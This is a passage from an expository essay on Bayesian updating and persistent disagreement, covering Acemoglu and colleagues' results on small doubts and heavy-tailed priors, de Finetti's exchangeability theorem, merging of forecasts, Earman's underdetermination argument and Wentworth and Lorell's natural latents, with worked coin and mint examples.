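Ann is 99% sure that the frequency will fall in the window she expects and that she will become nearly certain about the true state. She sees only a 0.1% chance that it will fall in one of Bob's windows, so she is 99.9% sure that he will end up back at 0.6. Bob believes the same about himself and her. Each expects the gap between them, now 0.30, to end up at 0.54 on average.

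The gap is at least 0.299 at every long-run frequency, so the lasting disagreement, unlike most of the earlier results, doesn't depend on whose probabilities we use.

Talking wouldn't help either, because Ann and Bob know each other's beliefs, see the same signals and have no private information to exchange. Aumann's agreement theorem doesn't apply because their priors differ.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, by Kartik, Lee and Suen, shows that when two people with different priors agree on how signals depend on the state, and higher signals favour higher states, each expects more information to bring the other's belief, on average, closer to their own prior. If Ann and Bob both knew that the frequencies were 0.7 and 0.3, Ann would expect Bob to learn the truth. Since she gives A probability 0.3, she would expect his final probability of A to average 0.3, whereas in the example above she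 expects it to stay at 0.6.

Suppose we remove the 1% of doubt and keep everything else. Ann is now certain of 0.7 and 0.3, and Bob of 0.8 and 0.2. If the frequency of $a$ turns out to be 0.7, Bob attributes the shortfall from 0.8 to chance. Both he and Ann become certain of A, because $a$'s still far outnumber $b$'s. But Bob goes on forecasting $a$ with probability 0.8 forever, and their whole-future distance stays at 1. With the 1% of doubt, they instead come to agree about every future signal but never about the state.

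### A long agreement in the middle

Bob doesn't lose faith in his windows at once. Suppose that 70% of the signals are $a$ at every stage.

| Signals so far | Ann's probability for A | Bob's probability for A | Gap on the state | Gap on the next signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 0.998 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
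| 500 | 0.998 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.40 | below 0.001 |

After 100 signals, Bob still thinks that the true frequency is nearly 0.8 and that he has seen slightly too few $a$'s by chance. Such a record is far more probable in state A than in state B, so he is 99% sure of A, like Ann. But each further signal gives an average of 0.015 nats of evidence against even the nearest edge of his window. His prior density was 1,981 times higher inside the window than around it, an advantage of 7.6 nats, which takes several hundred signals to overcome. Bob then accepts that the frequency is 0.7 and loses his reason for believing in A. The same signals therefore bring his forecasts into line with Ann's and make the two disagree about the state.

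Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this happens generally. In any standard model where the observers would come to agree, and for any tolerance, however small, and any finite length of time, small enough doubts will very probably leave the observers' beliefs about the state within that tolerance of each other for that long after an initial period. This is because a short record can't distinguish a small doubt from none.

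The theorem doesn't determine how soon the good period ends, which depends partly on how far apart the expected frequencies are, since evidence separates distant frequencies faster. In a case that Acemoglu and colleagues plot, with priors of 1/3 and 2/3, the doubt and the width of the windows are both about 0.001. Even so, the expected gap starts to grow quickly after about 30 signals and eventually approaches 5/9.

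### Vanishing doubt, lasting disagreement

Acemoglu and colleagues test whether the disagreement shrinks along with the doubt. They take a standard model, consider a sequence of beliefs that concentrate ever more tightly on its frequencies, and ask what each observer expects as the doubt vanishes.

Learning behaves as one would hope. Each observer's probability of coming close to certainty about the true state tends to 1.

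Agreement, however, can fail. For every standard model, even one in which Ann and Bob expect exactly the same frequencies, there is some series of this kind along which both become nearly certain that their beliefs about the state will stay more than a fixed distance apart. If their priors on the state differ, the series can be chosen so that their beliefs stay more than a fixed distance apart at every long-run frequency.

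Suppose that Ann's window in state A is centred on 0.749 and Bob's on 0.751, with each window 0.001 wide and 0.1% doubt. Their windows in state B are the mirror images. Ann and Bob seem to interpret the signals in the same way, but their windows don't overlap, and the density inside each is about a million times the density outside. If the frequency is 0.749, Ann becomes almost certain of A and Bob returns to 0.6. The gaps are nearly the same as in the table of limits, although the doubt is a tenth as large.

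To learn the true state, Ann only needs her density for that state to be much higher than her density for the other at the frequencies she considers almost certain. For her and Bob to agree, his density for the true state must also be much higher than his density for the other at those same frequencies. But Bob considers them almost impossible, so his near-certainty that the frequencies will fall in his own windows does not determine how he would react to the ones Ann expects.

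The claim is only that some small doubts cause lasting disagreement. If Ann and Bob had the same windows, their final probabilities would almost always be close.

### Why the tails decide

Acemoglu and colleagues show which small doubts break agreement when the beliefs' density ratios converge uniformly as the doubt shrinks, a condition the windows above don't satisfy. Under this condition, agreement survives if and only if, at each frequency that one observer expects, the other's density ratio in favour of the same state grows without limit.

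To see what this demands, suppose each observer thinks that the frequency in a state is the expected value plus a random error. The errors have a fixed shape $f$ and a scale $s$ that shrinks to 0. Ann expects 0.7 in state A, so look at Bob's reaction to a frequency of 0.7. If the state is A, his expected value of 0.8 was off by 0.1. If it is B, his expected value of 0.2 was off by 0.5. His density ratio in favour of A is therefore

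$$\frac{f(0.1/s)}{f(0.5/s)}.$$

As $s$ shrinks, both errors move further into the tails of $f$, and the ratio depends on how fast the tails fall. The table compares a normal curve with the heavy-tailed Cauchy curve, whose density falls like one over the square of the distance from the center.

| Scale of the error | Bob's ratio for A, normal | Bob's ratio for A, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 5.8 |
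| 0.1 | 160,000 | 13 |
| 0.05 | $7\times10^{20}$ | 20 |
| 0.01 | about $10^{521}$ | 24.8 |
| Limit | infinite | 25 |

With normal errors, Bob was badly wrong in either case, but an error of 0.5 is so much less probable than an error of 0.1 that he becomes certain of A. Ann knows this, so she expects him to agree with her. With Cauchy errors, the larger error is at most 25 times less probable, however small the scale, because it is five times as large and the density falls with the square of the distance. Bob therefore never becomes certain of A.

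Agreement generally breaks down when the tails are polynomial, meaning they fall like a power of the distance, as in the Pareto and $t$ distributions. It generally survives when they fall exponentially or faster, as in the exponential and normal distributions. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that heavy tails suit an observer who is unsure how reliable their own model is, since a $t$ distribution results when errors are normal but their spread is unknown. When such an observer sees a surprising frequency, they revise their model as well as their opinion about the state.

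The lasting disagreement under heavy tails can be small. With the Cauchy ratio of 25, Bob's odds on A go from 1.5 to 37.5, and he ends at 97.4%, less than three points from Ann. If Ann had expected a frequency of 0.55 in state A and 0.45 in state B, the distances from Bob's two expected values would be 0.25 and 0.35, the ratio would tend to only 1.96, and he would end at 75%. In this family, the lasting gap shrinks to nothing as Ann's and Bob's expected frequencies come together. So agreement is fragile in the sense that the gap doesn't vanish as the doubt does. A large gap between two people with nearly the same expectations requires something like the windows, where belief drops abruptly from near-certainty to a flat remainder.

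### Do people know which way a signal points?

Bob's reaction to the signals looks odd. He regards $a$ as typical of state A, and he becomes convinced of A if 80% of the signals are $a$, but he keeps his prior belief if the share is 70% or 90%. One might object that people generally know which state a signal favors, so seeing more $a$'s should never make them less confident of A.

The objection identifies an assumption that the result needs. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), the observers agree again if both are certain that $a$ appears more than half the time in state A and less than half the time in state B. If Bob spread his 1% of doubt only over frequencies on the correct side of one half for each state, he would consider a frequency of 0.7 impossible in state B, and observing it would make him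 certain of A.

Acemoglu and colleagues reply with two cases. In one, a university president must decide whether to promote a candidate from a field she doesn't know. The head of the department tells her that journal A publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in journal A would impress her, and five would impress her more, but 2,000 would make her doubt what she was told about the journal. In the other, inspectors look for radioactive residue in a country that may have a secret nuclear weapons programme. Residue at three sites seems conclusive. If they find it everywhere they look, the instruments are more likely faulty or responding to something in the local geology.

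These cases do show that a sensible person can become less confident as supporting evidence accumulates. They make it hard to insist that an observer must give probability 0 to having misunderstood the signals. The observers also don't need to consider the full range of frequencies possible. In the 2006 version, Acemoglu and colleagues note that it is enough, for example, for both observers to think that frequencies of 0.3 and 0.7 are each possible in either state.

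But 2,000 papers and residue in every building are extreme results, while a frequency of 0.7 is only a little below what Bob expected. To end at exactly 60%, he has to think that if his window is wrong, a frequency of 0.7 is as probable in state B as in state A. If he thought it ten times as probable in A, he would end at 94%, and the lasting gap with Ann would be 6 points instead of 40. So the cases support some lasting doubt, but they give less support to the assumption of equal probabilities that produces the 40-point gap.

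Part of the result holds even if more $a$'s never lower anyone's confidence in A. If any frequency above Ann's window for A also convinces her of A, and likewise for Bob, then Bob expects agreement, because the frequency he expects, 0.8, would convince both of them. Ann expects disagreement, because the frequency she expects, 0.7, is too low to convince Bob. Acemoglu and colleagues choose the expected frequencies so that each observer expects lasting disagreement in one of the two states. This is weaker than the earlier result, in which both were nearly certain they would disagree in either state.

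Observers who are certain about direction can still fail to agree if they also exclude some frequencies. In another of their examples, Ann and Bob both think that $a$ appears at least 75% of the time in state A. Ann thinks that it appears at most 25% of the time in state B, and Bob thinks at most 1%. Suppose the frequency is 24.5%. Ann becomes certain of B. Bob has ruled out 24.5% in either state, so, as in Berk's theorem, he settles on the allowed frequency with the smallest divergence from it. That is 75% rather than 1%, because so many $a$'s would be enormously improbable at a frequency of 1%, so he becomes certain of A. This disagreement arises only if Bob's limit for state B is below about 1.2%, and only for a narrow range of frequencies, but Ann gives that range positive probability.

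### When the same evidence pushes people apart

In the examples so far, only one observer's beliefs moved. The 2006 version also has an example in which both observers' beliefs move, in opposite directions. Suppose Bob thinks that if his window is wrong, the signals most likely point the wrong way. He assigns density 0.01 to frequencies on the wrong side of one half, and 0.0001 to those on the correct side outside his window. Ann's doubts have the same form around her own windows.

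If the frequency of $a$ is 0.3, as Ann expects in state B, her probability of A falls to 0.0002. For Bob, 0.3 is outside his window for state B, and he considers it a hundred times as probable in state A with misleading signals as in state B. His probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.993. The gap between them grows from 0.30 to 0.99, and each was about 99% sure beforehand that they would end up almost this far apart. The paper suggests that something similar happened in the debate over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, where believers presumably took contrary reports from inspectors and journalists as signs of bias.

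Later economists have tried to establish when such divergence is possible. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) cites a 2013 theorem by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff about two Bayesians who are uncertain about a single ordered quantity and know how a public signal depends on it. No signal can both lower the lower belief and raise the higher one. The theorem doesn't apply to Ann and Bob because they are uncertain about both the state and the meaning of the signals.

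Divergence of this kind can last only if some other possibility would produce the same signals as the truth. Otherwise, by Doob's theorem, both people would converge to the truth. Danenberg shows that the second uncertainty needn't be about the signals, so two people who know exactly what the evidence means can still diverge on every question at once.

Suppose there are two policy questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer, one of which is correct. Lena assigns probability 3/8 to both correct answers being liberal, 1/8 to both being conservative, and 1/4 to each mixed combination. Hugo has the same beliefs with liberal and conservative swapped. On each question, Lena gives the liberal answer a probability of 62.5% and Hugo gives it 37.5%. They both see unlimited evidence that reveals only whether the two correct answers match, and they do. Lena rules out the mixed combinations,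 and her probability for the liberal answer rises to 75% on both questions. Hugo's falls to 25%, so the gap on each question grows from 25 points to 50.

When there are two questions with two possible answers each, this is essentially the only kind of public evidence that can permanently drive people apart on both. Danenberg suggests that it may help explain political polarization. People who learn that liberal positions go together and conservative positions go together, but not which set is right, can rationally move towards opposite extremes.

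This divergence has limits. Lena's probability that *both* answers are conservative doubles from 12.5% to 25%, and Hugo's doubles from 37.5% to 75%, so they move in the same direction on the combined claim even though they moved in opposite directions on each part. Danenberg proves that after endless evidence of this kind, people can't also diverge on all such combined claims.

All these models make the evidence public and let the observers know each other's priors. Sethi and Yildiz, in *Public Disagreement*, study people who have private information and can't observe each other's priors. If the priors are correlated, all the private information eventually becomes public, and people's public beliefs are the same as if everyone had known the priors. If the priors are independent, some of it never does, and in large groups communication breaks down entirely. A listener who hears an unexpected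 opinion can't tell how much of it comes from evidence and how much from the speaker's prior.

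## Whether a disagreement that no toss can settle matters

After infinitely many tosses of the coin from an unknown mint, Ann and Bob give every further toss the same probability but remain 71 percentage points apart about which mint made it. Some people think this leaves them nothing to argue about, while others think the mint was the question that mattered from the start. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who developed the subjective theory of probability in the 1920s, took the first view furthest, arguing that even the coin's bias was only a way of summarising forecasts.

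### The bias as a summary of forecasts

For de Finetti, a probability is one person's degree of belief, which he measured by the odds at which that person would bet. *The subjective theory*, a book chapter about de Finetti and his contemporary Frank Ramsey, raises the difficulty that some probabilities, such as the chance that a uranium atom decays within a year, look like facts about the world. A coin's bias also looks like such a fact. If Ann has beliefs about the bias, they seem to be beliefs about an objective probability.

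De Finetti's answer starts from the tosses alone. A belief is exchangeable if the probability of a record depends on how many heads it contains and not on their order. Ann's original belief was exchangeable, since she gave probability 1/43,758 to every order of 7 heads and 3 tails. This condition doesn't mention a bias. His representation theorem, which Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996) explain in *De Finetti’s Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, is that for every exchangeable belief about an endless sequence there is a distribution $F$ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that any record of $k$ heads in $n$ tosses has probability

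$$\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dF(p).$$

Someone who believed the coin had an unknown bias $p$, with prior $F$ over its value, would use the same formula. So anyone who thinks the order of the tosses does not matter forecasts as if the coin had a bias, whether or not they believe it has one.

De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, gave a short proof that he credited to Aleksandr Khinchin. Suppose that $M$ of the first $N$ tosses land heads, where $N$ is much larger than $n$. Every order is equally probable, so the first $n$ tosses are like draws, without replacement, from a bag of $M$ heads and $N-M$ tails. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the probability of starting with head, head, tail is

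$$\frac{600\times599\times400}{1000\times999\times998} = 0.1442,$$

and a coin of bias 0.6 would give $0.6\times0.6\times0.4 = 0.1440$. The difference vanishes as $N$ grows. The observer's overall probability is then an average over the possible long-run shares of heads, and $F$ is the observer's belief about that share. What looked like a prior about a hidden property of the coin is a belief about the tosses.

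The proof needs an infinite sequence. If someone draws both slips from a bag that holds one marked heads and one marked tails, the two possible orders are equally probable, so the belief about the draws is exchangeable. But no $F$ can reproduce that belief, because every $F$ gives some probability to two heads or two tails.

De Finetti also proved that an observer with an exchangeable belief is nearly certain that their forecasts will get close to the observed share of heads. *Exchangeable Processes* adds a converse for stationary processes, in which the probability of a pattern doesn't depend on when it starts. If the forecasts in such a process depend only on past frequencies, the process is exchangeable. Ann's forecasting rule, $(k+1)/(n+9)$, therefore contains all her opinions about the tosses, and she could give it to someone without the curve over biases.

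In a 1974 preface quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, de Finetti described the theorem as a bridge between his approach and the older one. He compared his position to the positivism of the physicist Ernst Mach, and thought that laws of nature would keep all their practical value for forecasting even if calling them true were meaningless. On this view, Ann and Bob have nothing left to dispute once their forecasts merge. If no observation could ever decide a bet on the mint, neither could win it, so there would be no odds by which to measure Ann's 12% or Bob's 83%.

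### Which parameters a forecaster needs

An observer's belief about the tosses can be split into a parameter and a prior in infinitely many ways, so if the parameter is only a device, we need some reason to prefer one to another. Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning*, proposed two requirements. A parameter is learnable if someone who watches for long enough comes to forecast as well as someone who was told its value. It is sufficient for prediction if past tosses don't help someone who knows its value to forecast the distant future.

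An earlier version, *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning* (1997), tries several parameters on a coin of unknown bias. The same can be done for the coin from an unknown mint:

| Parameter | Learnable? | Sufficient for prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, trivially | No, because past heads still change the forecast |
| The mint | Yes | No, because someone who knows the mint must still learn the bias |
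| The bias | Yes | Yes |
| The bias and the mint | Yes | Yes, but the mint adds nothing |
| The whole sequence | No | Yes, trivially |

Jackson and colleagues prove that a parameter with both properties exists whenever the process is asymptotically mixing, which roughly means that after enough observations, a few more hardly affect forecasts of the distant future. Any two such parameters are equivalent, in that they give the same probabilities to the same long-run forecasts. One such parameter is always the information that would remain in the sequence after deleting any finite number of tosses from its start. For an ordinary coin, this is the long-run share of heads.

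By this standard the mint does not matter, and neither does the difference between the coin that is always fair and the coin whose bias fades as $1/(4m)$. Jackson and colleagues give a simpler example, a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3 on the first toss, depending on its type, and is fair afterwards. They treat a model with both types as equivalent to a model with no parameter.

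Some processes have a pattern that nobody can learn. Suppose new coins with independent, unknown biases keep entering the sequence, and each is tossed repeatedly. If new coins arrive often enough, someone who knew all the biases would always forecast a substantial share of the tosses better than an observer who did not, so the process is not asymptotically mixing.

Al-Najjar and Shmaya study stationary processes, where the natural parameter is the set of long-run frequencies of every pattern of results. In one of their examples, a hidden state of the economy is good or bad, stays the same from one period to the next with probability $p$, and matches the observed outcome with probability $q$. Even someone who knows $p$ and $q$ has to use the whole history to forecast the next outcome. They prove that the forecasts of an observer who starts without knowing $p$ and $q$ almost weakly merge with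 the forecasts of someone who knows them, and they show by example that the occasional exceptions are sometimes unavoidable. They argue that decisions depend on how good a person's predictions are, not on what the person believes about a parameter.

Another, practical reason to care more about forecasts than parameters is that we can check forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, heads come up on about 60% of the tosses for which the forecast was 60%. *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging* (Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky, 1999) proves that merging with the true law is equivalent to passing calibration tests. Once Ann's and Bob's forecasts have merged, the tosses can't show that either is better calibrated, whatever they think about the mint.

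### Theories with the same observations

John Earman objected in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that opinions can merge about observations without merging about theories. This is a serious objection for anyone who uses merging to explain agreement in science, because scientists disagree about what lies behind their observations as well as about what they will observe next.

Earman gave a more formal version in 1993, which Douven and Horsten (1998) examine in *Earman on Underdetermination and Empirical Indistinguishability*. He divided hypotheses into observational ones, which use only the vocabulary of the evidence, and theoretical ones, which go beyond it. He proved that if rival theoretical hypotheses have the same observable consequences, no method can reliably find the true one, even if the evidence includes every true statement in the observational vocabulary. Some observational rivals can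 be told apart even though neither has consequences for any finite record, such as "heads come up infinitely often" and "heads come up only finitely often". No complete sequence fits both, and a Bayesian with a countably additive belief is certain of learning which is true. The two mints differ from this case because the same complete sequence can come from either.

Douven and Horsten reply that Earman used two standards of evidence. In his theorem about theories, he counted even complicated general statements as evidence, but in his observational example he allowed only statements about finitely many named things. They apply one standard to both, counting whatever a direct observation can verify, including claims such as "some toss lands heads". They find that the contrast between observational and theoretical hypotheses survives and that the case for it is stronger than Earman's.

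Earman used this contrast to argue that we can be sceptical about theories without becoming sceptical about observations, a position close to de Finetti's. So the two sides largely agree about what the evidence can settle, and disagree about whether we can do without the rest. Earman also says that it doesn't matter exactly where we draw the line between theoretical and observational vocabulary, but in the case of the mint it matters a great deal.

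### A second coin from the same mint

Suppose Ann and Bob have learned that the first coin's bias is 0.6, and someone takes a second coin from the same mint. Mint X's coins land heads half the time on average, and mint Y's two thirds of the time. Ann gives mint Y a probability of 11.8%, so she forecasts heads with probability $0.5 + 0.118/6 = 0.52$. Bob gives mint Y a probability of 82.8%, so he forecasts heads with probability 0.64.

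They can now bet. If Bob pays Ann 58 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 on heads, each of them expects to gain about 6 cents. They disagree most about whether the second coin will land heads more than half the time in the long run, which Ann thinks is 53% probable and Bob thinks is 71% probable. Their whole-future distance for the second coin is 0.177, compared with 0.175 for the first coin before anyone had tossed it.

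This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. "Every future event" meant every event in the sequence Ann and Bob were watching, which didn't include the second coin. If they start tossing that coin, their forecasts for it will merge too, but they will still disagree about a third, untossed coin.

More coins from the same mint would settle the question. If the mint is Y, Ann needs to learn the biases of about 35 more coins to become 99% sure. If she tosses each coin only once, she needs about 120. She therefore learns far more about the mint from one toss of each of 120 coins than from endless tosses of one coin.

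De Finetti's theory can accommodate this. Cifarelli and Regazzini describe how he extended his theorem in 1938 to several sequences at once, where the order of the tosses doesn't matter within each sequence. An observer's belief about two coins is then a distribution over pairs of biases, and an opinion about the mint is part of how the observer connects the two coins. The general form of his theorem also applies to the coins themselves. If the order in which the coins arrive doesn't matter, the observer's belief is a mixture over possible distributions of biases, and "mint Y" is a name for one such distribution.

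So the mint summarises forecasts about coins as the bias summarises forecasts about tosses. Two people who will see only one toss could agree on its probability and disagree forever about the bias, yet few would conclude that the bias is meaningless. De Finetti's view gives no reason to dismiss the mint unless Ann and Bob are sure they will never encounter anything else that depends on it.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that, in most economic situations, people care about something other than the frequency of future signals. Economists who evaluate a policy want to know what that policy will do, not what other researchers will estimate for similar ones. Someone who buys an asset cares about the dividend, not further news of it. In the earlier drug example, after 70% of the signals were $a$, Ann was 99.9% sure that the drug worked and Bob was 60% sure, although they agreed about every later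 trial result. Suppose that taking the drug does 1 unit of good if it works and 2 units of harm if it doesn't. Ann expects a gain of nearly 1 unit and takes it. Bob expects a loss of 0.2 units and refuses.

This is a good answer to the claim that merged forecasts leave nothing to dispute, but it doesn't answer de Finetti, because the dividend and the effect of the policy are future observations that aren't part of the sequence of signals, just as tosses of the second coin aren't part of the first coin's sequence. If two mints made identical coins and nothing else anyone would ever observe or care about depended on which mint a coin came from, his view would seem right.

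### Moves that nobody makes

Ann and Bob can ask for a second coin, but in a game, the players' own choices may prevent the observation that would settle their disagreement.

Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) shows that, in repeated games, absolute continuity ensures that the players' forecasts merge with the actual course of play, so they end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium. But they may never learn what an opponent would do after a move that nobody makes.

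Suppose Nora and Omar run rival shops and set a high or low price each month. Each earns 10 a month if both prices are high and 5 if both are low, and a shop that undercuts the other earns 15 that month. Each payoff counts for 10% less than the one before, so high prices forever are worth 100 to each shop. Nora thinks that if she cut her price once, Omar would keep his low forever, which would make the cut worth only $15 + 0.9\times50 = 60$. In fact, Omar would treat a single cut as a clearance sale and ignore it, so it would be worth 105 to her.

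Nora never cuts her price, and both shops keep their prices high. She forecasts every month correctly, but a consultant who watched the same months could give the same forecasts and believe the opposite about how Omar would respond to a price cut. Absolute continuity doesn't rule out this disagreement, because it compares probabilities for what the players might observe, and Nora and the consultant both give zero probability to a month in which she cuts her price.

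Two players in a Nash equilibrium could still keep prices high forever, if each really would retaliate. Kalai and Lehrer later studied, in *Subjective Games and Equilibria*, play based on beliefs that nothing the players see contradicts. Here the unsettled belief determines what Nora does. She could test it at any time, but thinks the test would cost her 40.

### Translating one hidden variable into another

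If two people make the same predictions with different parameters, we can ask whether one person's parameter can still be expressed in terms of the other's. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask this about people from different cultures, about humans and AI systems, and about old and new scientific theories. In their setting, two observers agree about the probabilities of two groups of observations. Each observer's model also has a hidden quantity, called a latent variable, that fully explains how the two groups are related, meaning that the groups are independent given that variable.

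Wentworth and Lorell prove that Ann can guarantee that Bob's hidden variable determines hers, whichever one he uses, exactly when hers is redundant, meaning that either group of observations alone would reveal its value. They call a hidden variable a natural latent if it explains the relation and is redundant.

An endless sequence of tosses can be split into two groups, the odd-numbered tosses and the even-numbered tosses. The bias is a natural latent because the groups are independent given the bias and each reveals it through its share of heads. Suppose Bob uses some other variable that makes the groups independent. Given its value, the bias calculated from the odd tosses is independent of the bias calculated from the even tosses. But these are the same number, and a number can be independent of itself only if it is fixed, so Bob's variable must determine the bias.

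For the converse, Bob can use the odd tosses themselves as his hidden variable, because once he knows them, they give no further information about the even ones. If Ann's variable must be a function of Bob's in this case too, then the odd tosses alone must determine it. By the same argument, the even tosses alone must also determine it.

The mint is not a natural latent for the tosses of one coin. Even if you know the mint, the share of heads in the odd tosses is still correlated with the share in the even tosses, and you can't identify the mint from either group alone. If Bob's model contains only a bias, he can predict every toss as well as Ann does, but nothing in his model corresponds to her mint. If the observations are instead an endless series of coins from the mint, split into odd-numbered and even-numbered coins, then the mint is a natural latent too.

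The theorem also holds approximately, which matters because nobody sees an endless sequence. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two results nearly always match unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The second batch therefore leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the result of the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the result of the first batch.

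The guarantee holds only if the two observers divide the observations in the same way and already make the same predictions about them. Wentworth and Lorell note that the observers would still have to work out which of their words correspond. Even observers who can translate each other perfectly may disagree. Ivan and Julia watched a machine whose bias was the average of two settings, and each had a hidden variable that the tosses reveal. Ivan's "0.6 and 0.6" always corresponds to Julia's "0.7 and 0.5", so either can translate the other's statements perfectly. But they disagree about the settings, and if someone opened the machine, at least one of them would turn out to be wrong.
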